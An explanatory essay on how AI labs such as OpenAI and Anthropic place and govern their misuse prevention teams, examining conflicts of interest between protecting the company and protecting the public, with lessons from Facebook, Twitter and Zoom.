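# Conflicts of interest when one team protects both the AI lab and the public

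## What misuse prevention teams do and where their two duties conflict

Companies that run large AI models, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, employ misuse prevention teams to find and stop users who use those models to harm others. The harms include fraud, hacking, planned violence, child sexual abuse and political manipulation. These teams decide, or help decide, whether to close a user's account, whether to report the user to the police, and whether to tell the public what happened.

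The same staff also protect their employer. In OpenAI's job advertisement for a *User Safety & Risk Operations Analyst*, the teams "safeguard our products, users, and the company" from abuse. These duties usually don't conflict. But sometimes a finding that would protect the public would also embarrass the company, lose it a customer or expose it to a lawsuit, and the person who has the finding is paid by the company. Social media companies faced this problem before AI labs did, and much of the evidence on how to handle it comes from them.

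### The path of a flagged account

In a hypothetical case, a user asks a chatbot over several evenings about the layout of a former employer's building, the guards' shifts and the habits of a manager the user names. No single message clearly breaks a rule.

Software flags the account first. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists the tools: classifiers (models that sort text or behaviour into permitted and suspect kinds), reasoning models, blocklists, and hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images. OpenAI notes that some risks, like the one in the invented case, appear only over one long conversation or several conversations. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the company's classifiers are versions of Claude and can steer or stop the model's answer before anyone has looked at it. Engineers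 and data scientists build these systems, and the systems' settings determine how many cases a human sees.

Next, a trained reviewer, usually part of an operations group that works around the clock, reads the flagged messages in context. At OpenAI, the reviewer can dismiss the case as low risk, pass it up for closer review, or find that the user broke the usage policy (the rules on what users may do with the product) or may commit violence. For a serious breach, OpenAI closes all the user's accounts and tries to block new ones. The user can appeal.

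Most enforcement ends there. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* lists 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, with 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals, so roughly one appeal in ten succeeded. The total includes accounts banned for breaking Anthropic's commercial terms or its rules on which regions it serves, so it doesn't measure the number of dangerous people.

A ban does little for the manager in the invented case, so the reviewer escalates it to someone with more authority. At OpenAI, the case goes next to investigators. In its *Abuse Investigator* advertisement, OpenAI asks for at least twelve years of work on violent offenders or similar threats, and the job includes being on call for threats to life and briefing senior leadership. *Fighting the Forever War*, a draft textbook by Stamos, Grossman and Pfefferkorn, follows such an investigation at an imaginary social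 network. An investigator discovers that several accounts offering access to exploited children come from one phone. She gets her manager's permission before opening private messages, then hands the evidence to a lawyer on the law enforcement response team, who contacts the FBI.

OpenAI has a similar arrangement for referral, in which a company gives police information about a user without a legal order. Its Legal department advertised for someone to triage investigators' escalations and possible referrals in OpenAI's *Emergency Threat & Law Enforcement Response Specialist* (2025). The following spring, the same department advertised for someone to set the thresholds for referral and advise on high-risk cases in OpenAI's *Violence Risk & Legal Response Lead* (2026). Job advertisements don't show who prevails in internal disagreements, but these two give the Legal department responsibility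 for the threshold. OpenAI refers a user when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others. O'Leary (2026) told the Canadian government on OpenAI's behalf that the company had detected the account of the person who later carried out the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, put it through human review and banned it, but had not referred the user because the case did not meet an earlier version of this test.

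US law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and Anthropic filed 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026. Because the company must report such material once it has identified it, there is little room for a conflict.

The last possible step is disclosure to regulators, victims, other companies or the public. Threat intelligence staff write up the cases that the company chooses to publish, while public policy and communications staff usually lead contact with governments and the press. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), for example, describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic selected the most notable and novel cases rather than typical ones.

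Reviewers and investigators judge how dangerous a user is. The authority to decide whether to tell the police or the public rests with people further up the escalation path, who must also consider the company's legal and political position.

### Neighbouring teams, and two meanings of "policy"

The work is spread over so many departments partly because of how it began. The term "trust and safety", which social media and other online companies use for preventing abuse by and of users, emerged between 1999 and 2010, and the auction site eBay was among the first to use it, according to *Introduction to Trust & Safety* from TSPA, the field's professional association. Charlotte Willner, who then ran the association, told the security firm Nisos in a 2021 podcast that the field grew out of two groups. One dealt with money, and its fraud specialists often sat in security teams and talked to the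 FBI. The other dealt with users and grew out of customer support, where staff hired to answer questions ended up handling stalkers, furious customers and unwanted nudity. Over time the fraud staff often came across drugs and sexual exploitation, and the support staff often came across cases for the police, so the groups began to work together but never fully merged.

Both traditions continue at the AI labs. OpenAI's *User Safety & Risk Operations Analyst, Global Response*, a job advertisement for a post in Dublin, places trust and safety operations inside the Support organisation, while the investigators have their own team.

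Misuse prevention is different from security. A security team protects the company's own systems, models, data and employees from attack. At OpenAI, its concerns include theft of intellectual property by insiders, according to the company's *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection & Response*. Trust and safety, as Stamos and his co-authors describe it, deals with "the technically correct use of products in a manner that causes harm". Someone who breaks into a database has made the system do what its engineers never intended, but someone who asks a chatbot for a persuasive letter and sends it to pensioners as a scam has used a product that worked as designed.

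Safety research on models studies how the model itself tends to behave. Researchers and training staff may teach it to refuse a request for malware, while the misuse team deals with the person who keeps asking. The two kinds of work depend on each other. Anthropic's Safeguards team, which does the company's misuse prevention, also advises the staff who train Claude and tests new models before release. Legal compliance covers what the law requires, such as answering a search warrant. Most decisions about misuse go well beyond those requirements, so a team often can't rely on the law to decide what to do.

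The word "policy" has two meanings in these companies. A usage policy is a set of rules for users, and the people who write it are often called simply the policy team. The public policy team, which many companies call government affairs or global affairs, manages the company's relations with governments and its political reputation.

Job titles blur the line between experts on a company's rules and its political advisers. Neil Potts, who had led the development of Facebook's rules on content, later held the title "Public Policy Director, Trust & Safety Policy", according to Santa Clara University's *Neil Potts*. At OpenAI, a "Vice President of Global Policy" signed the letter to Canada that explained the company's rules on police referral. However, an OpenAI advertisement for a lawyer on platform abuse lists Policy and Global Affairs as separate teams. Anyone judging such a company therefore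 needs to know which policy team took part in a decision, because "Policy approved it" may mean either that an expert on the rules found no breach or that a political adviser expected no trouble.

### Where the duties coincide

Much of the time the company and the public want the same thing. In one case from Anthropic's 2026 report, criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole AI access keys, the credentials that let a customer's software use a model. They used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Cutting off that key helps its rightful owner, the next victims and Anthropic. Cutting off a fraudster who pays for accounts with stolen cards and uses the accounts to write scams also helps both the company and the public.

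Facebook made a general argument of this kind in *Helping People Have Safe Experiences Is Best for Our Business* (2021). The company said it had always had a commercial incentive to remove harmful content, because users do not want to see it and advertisers do not want to appear beside it. It pointed to more than $5 billion of spending on safety and security that year. The argument is fair, but it works best for harm that customers can see. A pensioner who receives a scam letter is often not a customer of the AI company and may never find out that a chatbot wrote it, so market pressure gives that victim much less protection.

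Even where the lab and the public share an interest, their priorities can differ. Anthropic's report lists distillation, which means training a rival model on an existing model's answers, as one of seven areas of harm, alongside surveillance and biological misuse. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) named the Chinese labs Moonshot and DeepSeek among those that Anthropic accused. OpenAI's *Technical Abuse Investigator* advertisement likewise lists distillation with terrorism, fraud and child exploitation. Distillation may have wider dangers, but it most directly harms the company whose model a rival copies. Investigators who work on it have less time for harms to people outside the company, such as fraud.

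### Four situations in which they conflict

**A finding can show that the product helped to cause harm.** In September 2017 Alex Stamos, then Facebook's chief security officer, briefed the board's audit committee. His team had found hundreds of fake accounts and about $100,000 of advertising by a Russian propaganda organisation. When a director asked whether the team had found everything, Stamos said it probably had not. According to his account in the textbook, the next day Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer, told him in front of more than twenty colleagues that he had betrayed her and Mark Zuckerberg. This is only his side of the story, and he grants that she had reason to be frustrated. Still, it shows that people can be reproached for an honest answer. The conflict is sharper at AI labs, because Anthropic's investigators try to measure "uplift", the extra harm an attacker managed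 with AI compared with working without it, and better measurement gives stronger evidence against their own product.

**The harmful use brings in revenue.** Closing a free account loses the lab almost nothing. Closing the account of a business that sends millions of requests a month may lose it a contract, and the salesperson who won that contract may object. In its job advertisement for Dublin, OpenAI asks analysts to handle high-risk and high-visibility customer cases "with care" and to work with account teams as needed. This is reasonable, since a wrongful ban can shut down an innocent firm. But the account team knows what the customer is worth, and nobody involved in the decision represents the people the customer may be defrauding. TSPA acknowledges in *The Purpose and Role of T&S Teams* that protecting users can conflict with growth and marketing, and that rules which protect users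 can make life harder for developers and advertisers.

**Reporting creates legal or political risk.** A referral leaves a record that the company knew something. It may also bring complaints about surveillance, or a public argument about why the model answered the user in the first place. Silence has risks too. OpenAI faces lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge alleging that its global affairs team blocked a warning to the police, which the company denies (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). Outsiders can't easily tell why a company stayed quiet, because it could cite privacy either to protect users, who have a real interest in it, or to avoid an awkward report.

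**The threatened person works for the company.** People have threatened Anthropic's staff, so this case is more than hypothetical. Embarrassment, lost revenue and legal risk mostly push a company towards doing too little, whereas a threat against a colleague pushes it towards doing more than it would for a stranger. Staff may search the user's conversations more widely, or call the police on thinner evidence. The company owes its employees protection, and Willner mentioned that support staff would refer threats against the company itself to the physical security division. The conflict arises if the same people apply different thresholds to threats against colleagues and threats against anyone else. A simple test is to ask whether the company would do the same if the threatened person were a stranger.

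### Conflict of interest without misconduct

No one in these situations has done anything wrong yet. A conflict of interest arises from a person's position, when their job requires them to judge on behalf of one party while their pay, promotion or loyalty ties them to another. Misconduct is an act, such as deleting a finding or lying to a regulator. A judge who owns shares in a company has a conflict as soon as that company's case reaches the court, even if the ruling is correct.

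A team can have a conflict of interest even if all its members are honest, so pointing out the conflict does not accuse anyone of misconduct. The remedy is to change who decides or who sets the decider's pay, whereas misconduct calls for an investigation and perhaps a dismissal.

This is why the reporting line (the chain of managers who control a team's goals, budget, pay and promotions) matters even when everyone acts in good faith. In an invented example, reviewers handle 1,000 borderline cases a year and, on their own judgment, would refer 500 to the police. Their manager, who also answers for the company's relations with governments, asks for one more round of evidence before each referral but never before a dismissal. If one referral in ten fails that extra round, the company makes 50 fewer referrals a year. Nobody has lied, and each of the 50 files contains a defensible reason. The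 extra round may even be a good idea, since some of those users meant nothing by what they wrote. The bias comes from requiring it only for referrals, so an auditor would never find it by reading a single file.

Cunningham's *Political Influences on Content Policy* (2020), an internal memo by a departing Facebook employee, describes a similar conflict. At Facebook, one organisation was responsible for both writing the content rules and keeping governments happy. Cunningham quotes a colleague who had heard from many content policy staff that they felt pressure to align their recommendations with policymakers' interests, and who blamed the shared chain of management. He also quotes Stamos, who had left the company by then, on how hard it is to decide by principle "when you are also measured on" keeping politicians from regulating or investigating the firm. The memo also describes a July 2020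 veto of changes to group recommendations, explicitly because they might upset political actors. Cunningham selected his examples to make a case, and they concern political speech, where government influence is probably strongest, so they are better evidence that political pressure can affect decisions than of how often it does.

One of Cunningham's colleagues worried that following his advice could hasten the company's end and so put its other good work at risk. The official explanation for involving public policy staff was that they supplied translation, local context and knowledge of regulatory risk. Cunningham replied that an independent team could supply much of this, and that the staff who deal with governments could go on managing those relationships and explaining decisions without making them. This arrangement depends on the decision-makers' independence, however, and an adviser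 who controls their budget and promotions can influence decisions without formal authority over them.

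## Choosing where the team reports

The manager a misuse prevention team reports to is also the first to hear its bad news. Companies have no standard place for the team. *Advice for Building a World-Class Trust and Safety Function* (2024), from the executive search firm Spencer Stuart, lists legal, operations and product as the most common homes for trust and safety, and TSPA's notice for a panel discussion, *Reading Between the Reporting Lines*, adds information security. Often nobody has really chosen where the team goes. The team that Maxim, Parecki and Cornett built at the video-meeting company Zoom began in customer support, and in *How to Build a Trust and Safety Team In a Year* they say they suspect that most teams start out in whatever department the first people doing the work happened to be in.

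Spencer Stuart argues that the team can work well wherever it reports if its leader has enough voice and authority. The firm has a financial interest in this view because it recruits such leaders, but the view has some merit, since a determined leader can win arguments from a weak position. She has to keep winning them, though, and her successor will be in the same weak position without her reputation. Whoever chooses where the team reports should therefore ask how each option would work under an honest manager of average courage.

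### Security

Security departments already have much of what a misuse investigator needs, including access to logs, contacts at other companies and staff who expect calls at night. OpenAI does some of its misuse work in its Security department. According to the job advertisement *Technical Threat Investigator, Threat Intel Engineering*, the department's Threat Intelligence team protects the company's technology, people and research, and also hunts for hackers who use OpenAI's models in their attacks. Its investigators combine company records with public sources and data from vendors. Giving one team both jobs makes sense because the attackers who target the company overlap with those who misuse its models. If a gang tries to break into the company and also uses its model to write malware, two separate teams might each hold half the evidence.

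A security chief's first job is to prevent breaches of the company's own systems. The theft of a model's weights, the files that contain the trained model, could end that person's career. A fraudster who uses a chatbot to rob 400 pensioners doesn't breach those systems, so the fraud doesn't appear in the figures the company uses to judge its security chief. When an investigator has time to pursue only a state hacking group or a romance scammer, the investigator will usually pursue the hackers, because they also threaten the company and people trained in security know how to chase them.

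Security staff also keep secrets, because an attacker who learns how the company caught him will change his methods, and others may exploit a flaw they hear about before engineers can fix it. In misuse cases, the same habit can keep information from people who need it. A fraud victim can't alert her bank if nobody tells her about the fraud, and a rival lab can't close the same criminal's accounts if it never hears of him. A security chief would probably least welcome a finding that combines both problems, such as evidence that criminals used a stolen customer key for weeks while the company's own monitoring missed it.

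Security departments may also investigate employees. Anthropic's *Insider Risk Investigator, Technical and Human Intelligence* describes a job that uses technical analysis and sensitive interviews to protect the company's people, data and infrastructure. An AI lab needs such investigators. But a misuse analyst who believes the company is hiding a danger might contact a regulator. If the analyst and the investigators work in the same department, the analyst's own boss may also be in charge of finding the leak. A company that places misuse prevention under security should at least give insider investigations to a different manager.

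An auditor can detect a bias towards the company's own assets by adding up the hours investigators spend on each type of victim. If most of the hours go to stolen accounts, copied models and leaks, and few victims outside the company receive a warning, the team has become a second security team for the company.

A company can also hire people with security skills without placing them in the security department. In its job posting *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Cyber Harm* (2026), Anthropic seeks someone who knows about malware analysis or exploit development and places the job in its Safeguards department. The need for expertise is thus a good reason to recruit security specialists and share tools with the security team, but a weaker reason to put the whole team under the security chief.

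### Public policy

Many hard cases involve governments, and public policy staff understand governments better than most investigators do. They may know which police force would use a referral to arrest a dissident, or how a regulator will interpret an incident report. Putting misuse prevention under them also helps the company give officials a consistent message.

Public policy and communications staff are a poor choice to run the team because of their other duties. TSPA's *Key Functions and Roles* lists campaigns "to shape public and political opinion about the platform" as part of their job. A manager with that job has little reason to welcome evidence that consultants to a governing party used the model to run fake accounts, especially if the same government is drafting an AI law.

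The bias would show in political cases, which would take longer, go through more drafts and end more often in an exception. An auditor could compare how long decisions take in cases that involve a politician and in similar cases that don't. Facebook's staff argued for years over this kind of influence.

Public policy staff can still advise the team without managing it, and OpenAI lists global affairs among the teams that work with its abuse investigators.

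### Legal

Referrals raise privacy law questions, and lawyers already handle warrants and other demands from the police. Maxim and her co-authors see responsibility for police requests as a reason to place the team under legal or compliance. Lawyers are also used to applying rules consistently and recording their reasons, and a general counsel can tell a chief executive that a plan is illegal.

However, a company lawyer's client is the company, and a general counsel succeeds when the company avoids or wins lawsuits. This often makes written findings unwelcome. An analyst's email that reads "the model helped him plan it, and we saw it in June" could later become evidence in court. A lawyer may properly ask staff to send such drafts to counsel first, so that the company can claim attorney-client privilege, which keeps confidential legal advice out of court. But if analysts start phoning instead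 of writing, the company loses its record of past cases, and new reviewers can't learn from them. Warning signs include files that contain facts but never conclusions, and a referral threshold that exactly matches the legal minimum.

Legal caution can also favour disclosure. After families sue a company for failing to warn the police, its general counsel has a reason to refer more users, including some who meant no harm. The team's threshold for referring users may then depend on the latest lawsuit rather than on evidence about who is dangerous.

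According to TSPA's *Approaches to Trust & Safety*, a team that reports to the chief legal officer may concentrate on compliance and have no direct influence on new products.

### Product and operations

Product managers control the features that can stop abuse before an investigator sees it. In early 2020, strangers began breaking into Zoom meetings, including school lessons, to shout abuse or show obscene images. Zoom froze new features for 90 days to work on privacy, safety and security. It gave hosts better tools, including a button that pauses a meeting while they remove and report the intruder. These tools helped a teacher in the middle of a lesson much more than closing offenders' accounts one by one would have.

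But product managers also have targets for users, revenue and launch dates. Trust and safety leaders interviewed by Spencer Stuart warned against placing the work under product, because colleagues focused on growth can see it as an obstacle. A product head would especially dislike hearing, two weeks before a launch, that a new voice feature is very good at imitating people's relatives. If safety reviews keep finding serious problems and no launch is ever delayed, the reviews have stopped influencing decisions.

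Operations departments usually run the first human review already, and they hear from victims directly. But their managers usually aim to clear many cases quickly and cheaply, which suits spam better than stalking. If performance is measured by cases closed per day, an analyst who spends three days tracing one stalker's accounts looks much less productive than a colleague who bans 300 spammers in the same time.

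Zoom's early system for handling abuse reports shows how a queue can unintentionally distort priorities. Users reported abuse by email, and analysts worked through the messages roughly in order. Maxim and her co-authors found that this favoured the oldest cases, the most insistent complainants and people who knew a Zoom employee over the most serious cases. The company later built software to rank reports by severity. A designer who has the team report to operations should watch for handling times that fall while offenders keep returning under new names.

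TSPA makes a similar point about trust and safety departments reporting to the chief operating officer, as they often do. This reporting line ties their work closely to the needs of the business, and may lead the company to put safety second when it conflicts with revenue.

### Research

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, argued for this placement in July 2026, when the company put its safety teams under a vice president of research and safety. According to TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026), Chen told staff that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. He was discussing safety teams in general, and OpenAI's abuse investigators work in a separate department. But his argument applies well to the technical side of misuse prevention, because the people who train a model can teach it to recognise a scam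 that investigators discovered last week.

Critics argued in reply, without citing figures, that a safety team inside research has less power to delay or block a product. A research head wants to release capable models on time, and would rather not hear that a new model gives attackers real help, or that the safeguard that stops them also makes the model worse for honest users.

Research departments may also favour scientifically interesting problems. A new route to a biological weapon can occupy a whole team of researchers who would spend little time on fake invoices, which harm far more people in an ordinary month but offer little to publish. If the investigators report to research, their findings may lead to tests and papers while the accounts involved stay open. Someone judging the team can check for this by tracing a few findings to see whether anyone banned the user, warned the victim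 or considered calling the police.

### An independent unit

An independent unit removes the most obvious conflict of interest, because the managers whose products it judges no longer control its budget, pay or leadership. The company can evaluate the unit's head on accuracy, counting both the harm the unit catches and the innocent users it leaves alone.

Reporting to the chief executive does not by itself make a misuse unit independent. TSPA notes that this reporting line conventionally signals that trust and safety is a priority, and it gives the team's leader access to the person who can settle disputes. But the chief executive also answers for revenue and the share price. For the unit to be independent, someone else must control its budget and decide whether to dismiss its head, and in most companies that means the board or one of its committees. The board's own independence then matters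 too. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its stock market listing, a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company generally elects a majority of the directors. A misuse unit that reported to such a board would be further from management than one that reported to a board the founders chose.

An independent unit may also be biased, towards banning and referring too many people. It can ask for a larger budget if it finds a lot of harm, and nobody praises it for correctly leaving a harmless user alone. Its head would probably rather not hear how many of its bans were mistakes, so someone outside the unit should count successful appeals.

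The unit can also become isolated. Without engineers of its own, it has to ask product teams for data and changes to the model, and those teams may stop inviting it to meetings. If the unit first learns about a new feature from the company's press release, it is too isolated to do its job, even if its budget is protected.

Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, thinks changing where the team reports would not solve the problem. He told Bond that the only people examining the safety systems are "the same people who make money from it", and he wants regulation that gives outsiders independent authority. Investigators' pay supports his point, because OpenAI offers its technical abuse investigators shares as well as a salary of up to $425,000. A scandal that lowers the company's value therefore also lowers their wealth. A company could reduce this conflict by paying the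 unit's senior staff entirely in cash, although it might then struggle to recruit them.

### One central team or specialists in each product

A company also has to decide whether to keep its misuse staff in one team. TSPA describes two basic models. In the central model, a single team under one leader writes the rules, enforces them and advises on new products. In the dispersed model, specialists work throughout the company and report to the heads of its business units.

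Spreading specialists across product teams gives them an early say in design, because they work beside the people who build the product. It also makes patterns across products harder to see. A gang might use a company's chatbot, image generator and coding tool to run one fraud. If each product's software passes an account to a human after ten suspicious requests, and the gang makes four in each product, none of the three teams investigates. A central team that added the requests together would count twelve, which is enough to trigger a review.

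The models also create different conflicts of interest. Under dispersal, a specialist who wants to delay a launch reports to the person who wants it to go ahead. TSPA warns that this reporting line can encourage staff to follow business leaders who focus only on growth and profit. Separate teams may also treat the same conduct differently, so one product bans a user and another doesn't.

The central model has weaknesses too. Other departments may see the team as an expense and an obstacle, and leave it out of discussions about new services. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) says a central team can also become a place where warnings "go to be filed rather than acted on". OpenAI had divided its catastrophic risk assessments among specialists by subject, while denying that it had disbanded the team. According to the article, the drawback of this division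 is that no single team sees the whole picture.

Most large technology companies have chosen a central team, according to TSPA, though some with several very large services mix central and product-based teams. For misuse prevention, the central model is the better starting point because offenders move between products and because product heads don't set the specialists' pay. A company can still get much of the benefit of product-based teams by seating some central staff with the product teams while their central manager sets their pay.

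Central teams can divide their work by job, by product or by type of abuse. OpenAI and Anthropic both divide some of their work by type of abuse. OpenAI's *Child Safety Enforcement Specialist* describes one team that handles detection, review and enforcement for child safety. Anthropic has advertised for a specialist in hacking and, in *Safeguards Enforcement Lead, Frontier Abuse Enforcement*, for someone to lead its work against users who train rival models on Claude's answers. Specialist teams build expertise, and they let an auditor see how many people work on fraud and how many on protecting the company's own models. But they can miss cases that involve more than one type of abuse. Blackmailing a teenager with sexual images is both extortion and child exploitation, so someone needs the authority to assign the case to a team.

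### Separating the reporting line from the decision right

A company can place a team in one department and give some of the team's decisions to someone outside that department. For example, product engineers can build the software that detects threats, while someone outside product decides whether to refer a threat to the police. The engineers still know the system and help plan it, but the head of product can't stop a referral.

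Zoom offers a detailed example. In 2022 its trust and safety team belonged to Compliance, under an executive who reported to the chief operating officer. The team had 27 core staff and worked with about 35 specialists from elsewhere, including engineers who spent most of their time on trust and safety but reported to Engineering. Decisions about whether users had broken the rules followed a separate path with four levels:

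1. Reviewers, some of them contractors, decided the simpler cases.
2. Zoom's own analysts took the cases that the reviewers couldn't settle quickly.
3. The team's leaders decided controversial cases by consensus and recorded each decision for later use. They also took cases that came from executives or the communications team.
4. When the leaders couldn't agree, a panel of eight employees from different parts of the company decided.

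The panel met every month, and its members served for one or two years. This made it harder for one executive to settle a difficult case in private. Another reason to spread decisions among several people, according to Maxim and her co-authors, is that a lone decision-maker can become a scapegoat.

The panel was less independent than it looks, because senior leaders nominated its members, who presumably still reported to their usual managers between meetings. It also met monthly, which is too slow for a threat to life, and Zoom had a direct electronic link to the FBI for those reports. An AI lab that copies the design would need a small group on call at all hours to decide on urgent referrals.

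Formal authority to make decisions can also mean little if another department controls what the decision-maker sees. Suppose product engineers run software that sends a referral officer 200 conversations a day. They then raise the threshold for referral to reduce false alarms, and the number falls to 120. The officer still decides every case that arrives but never learns about the other 80.

The officer therefore needs some control over the threshold and should receive a random sample of the conversations below it. If the officer reads 50 of the 80 and finds two credible threats, the company knows the new setting misses real cases. The officer also needs direct access to the records, so that an investigation doesn't depend on the product team's goodwill.

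The officer shouldn't report to the product head either, since a manager who sets someone's bonus can sway their decisions without any formal say in them.

### Who oversees the work at OpenAI and Anthropic

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond in September 2026 that the legal department and the Intelligence and Investigations team, which investigates misuse, both report to him. He denied that the investigators report in any way to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, whom plaintiffs accuse of blocking the Tumbler Ridge referral.

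If Kwon's description is right, the investigators don't report through public policy, which removes one conflict, but they are still not an independent unit. Kwon also oversees the company's lawyers, so he could settle a disagreement between an investigator who wants to call the police and a lawyer who doesn't. He has publicly defended the company against the lawsuits over its referral decision. He therefore has a reason to prefer findings that support the company's account, whether or not he acts on it.

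Political and communications concerns can influence investigators even if they don't report to the teams responsible for those concerns. In the job posting *Strategic Narrative and Impact Lead, Intelligence and Investigations*, OpenAI seeks someone to "develop and own a clear, consistent narrative" about its work against abuse, in partnership with Communications and Global Affairs. OpenAI also asks this person to explain uncertainty and avoid overstating findings, and investigators need good writers. But a team with a narrative to maintain may find it harder to publish a result that contradicts it.

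Other departments at OpenAI handle other parts of the work. The Threat Intelligence team is in the Security department, so at least two departments divide or share investigations of hacking. The same security advertisement lists Product Policy as a separate team and doesn't name an executive above Product Policy or Security. On safety research, TNW wrote in July that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety. In August, OpenAI told TNW that its research leaders on cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

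Anthropic puts more of the work in one department. Its 2026 job data list "Safeguards (Trust & Safety)" with no parent department, and the advertisement for a cyber analyst mentions its policy design team. Anthropic's *Technical Threat Investigator, Safeguards* places investigators there too. The people who write the usage policy and many of those who enforce it appear to share a department, so experts on the rules hear quickly where those rules fail. The missing parent department doesn't show that Safeguards is independent. Its head still reports to someone, and the cyber advertisement doesn't name that person.

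Anthropic's research on how its models behave belongs to a separate team, which Anthropic's *Alignment* describes as studying the risks of models and training Claude to be helpful, honest and harmless. The company has also strengthened its government work. *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy* (Dastin, 2026) reports that it appointed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar as its first chief global affairs officer. Law360's *Anthropic Appoints New General Counsel* reports that its previous general counsel moved to a role coordinating with governments abroad. Neither appointment shows who decides on referrals, but anyone judging the company should ask whether Cuéllar's department can delay or block a referral.

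An outsider should ask slightly different questions about Google, Microsoft and Meta, because each had large departments for security and for trust and safety before it released a chatbot. xAI is in a similar position because of its close ties to the social network X. At such companies, several executives could plausibly be responsible when someone misuses a model. An outsider should ask each company which executives are in charge of misuse investigations, security, usage policy and safety research, and who decides when they disagree.

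### The options compared

| Placement | Main strength | Manager's usual goal | Unwelcome finding | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Investigators, tools and speed | No breaches of the company's systems | Criminals exploited a gap in the company's own monitoring | Few hours spent on victims outside the company |
| Public policy | Knowledge of governments | Good relations with officials | A political ally misused the model | Slower decisions in political cases |
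| Legal | Knowledge of privacy and reporting law | Few lawsuits and small losses | Written evidence that the company knew of a danger | Files without conclusions |
| Product | Power to change features | Growth and punctual launches | A new feature helps criminals | Reviews that never delay a launch |
| Operations | Trained reviewers at all hours | Many cases closed at low cost | A complex case needs days of work | Offenders who return under new names |
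| Research | Ability to retrain models | Capable models, released on time | A new model gives attackers real help | Papers about abuse by users whose accounts stay open |
| Independent unit | Freedom from the managers it judges | Accurate decisions | Many of its own bans were mistakes | No access to data or product plans |

### A choice for two invented companies

**The first company has 150 staff** and sells an AI writing assistant to small businesses. It employs three misuse specialists, one security engineer and no lawyers, though it has an outside law firm. A full independent unit would be too large for a company this size, and splitting the three specialists among the product teams would leave each one working alone. An early member of Zoom's team said "It's just me; I'm it" when describing that position to Maxim and her co-authors.

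The misuse lead should report to the chief executive. In a company this size, the chief executive will hear about every serious case anyway, and the product head is the only other manager with enough staff to absorb the team. But the chief executive probably also sells to the largest customers, so the lead should have the right to close any account, and to refer any imminent threat to the police, once a second trained person agrees. If the second person disagrees, the two call the law firm, and if no lawyer answers within an hour, the lead decides. The chief executive can review the decision afterwards but can't stop it.

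Someone always has to be available for those decisions. A week has 168 hours, so three people would each be on call for 56 hours on top of their normal work. If the company trains the security engineer and two support staff to share the duty, each person would be on call for 28 hours. The lead should also keep a list of every decision a senior colleague objected to, and send it each quarter to a director who doesn't work for the company.

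**The second company has 5,000 staff** and offers a chatbot, a coding tool and direct access to its models for other businesses. TSPA's *Teams and Roles* describes the investigations team at companies with fewer than 10,000 employees as one manager with one to four staff. That would be far too few here, because an AI company can have hundreds of millions of users and only a few thousand employees. It should size the team by the number of serious cases.

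If there are enough cases to justify 100 people, the company can afford an independent central unit. The unit's head should deal with the chief executive on daily matters, but a board committee should set the budget and decide on the head's pay and dismissal. The unit could employ 55 reviewers and investigators, 10 usage policy writers and 10 data analysts. The other 25 people would sit with the product teams to hear about new features early, but the unit would set their pay.

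The engineers who build detection software should stay in engineering, as they did at Zoom. The unit should approve their thresholds and read a regular sample of what the software lets through. Security should keep handling insider threats and attacks on the company's systems, and it should also take over distillation, so that distillation and fraud cases no longer need the same investigators. The two departments will still investigate some of the same criminals, so they need a shared case system.

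A duty officer in the unit and a second investigator should decide urgent referrals together. A company lawyer should advise them, but should be able to stop a referral only by writing down which law it would break. The risk of a lawsuit would not be enough to stop one. Public policy staff should normally hear about a referral after the decision, but the duty officer may ask them beforehand whether a foreign police force is likely to abuse the information.

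This design has drawbacks. The 25 specialists will work for one manager while sitting with another, product heads will complain about delays, and the unit may become too quick to refer. Internal audit should sample the referrals as well as the dismissals, so that the unit's own staff aren't the only people checking for excessive referrals.

Either company might choose differently if its abuse were mostly technical or financial. Maxim and her co-authors suggest that a company facing mainly stolen cards and hijacked accounts may do best with a team in engineering or finance and strong support from lawyers. A finance chief has a strong reason to pursue card fraud because it costs the company money. That incentive doesn't extend to a user who threatens to kill someone, so the company would still need someone outside finance to decide those cases.

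## What happened when social media companies moved these teams

Twitter and Facebook, whose parent company was renamed Meta in 2021, have both moved, split up or cut the teams that deal with misuse. The best-documented changes came in 2018, 2020, 2022 and 2025. Each time, something besides the team's place in the company also changed, so the results are hard to interpret.

### Facebook's security team, 2016–2018

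Until early 2018 Alex Stamos, Facebook's chief security officer, ran a department that handled security and a good deal of misuse prevention, with teams for child sexual abuse, terrorism, fraud and abuse by governments. Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer, oversaw his department and the legal and policy teams. The executives who decided what features to build and how to measure their success were outside her part of the company. In a September 2018 interview, Frontline's *Alex Stamos*, he said the safety and security staff had worked "kind of in the corner", without enough of a relationship with the people who designed the product.

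This division helps to explain why Facebook missed a Russian propaganda campaign in 2016. That spring, Stamos's threat intelligence staff noticed hackers from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, researching targets connected with the US election, and told the FBI. About half of these staff had come from US intelligence agencies, and they knew how to look for hackers. A different group worked on fake news, which it treated mostly as a problem of poor-quality content. Neither group was looking for the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran fake American accounts but did no hacking.

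After the election, Stamos's department sent senior executives a report on Russian activity, and Zuckerberg and others ordered a wider investigation of fake news. Staff built a classifier to pick politically divisive posts out of billions. They then looked for hidden connections between the accounts behind those posts and tried to identify the people running each cluster. Most clusters made money from advertisements on their own websites. A few had no visible source of income, and the investigators couldn't tell who was running them.

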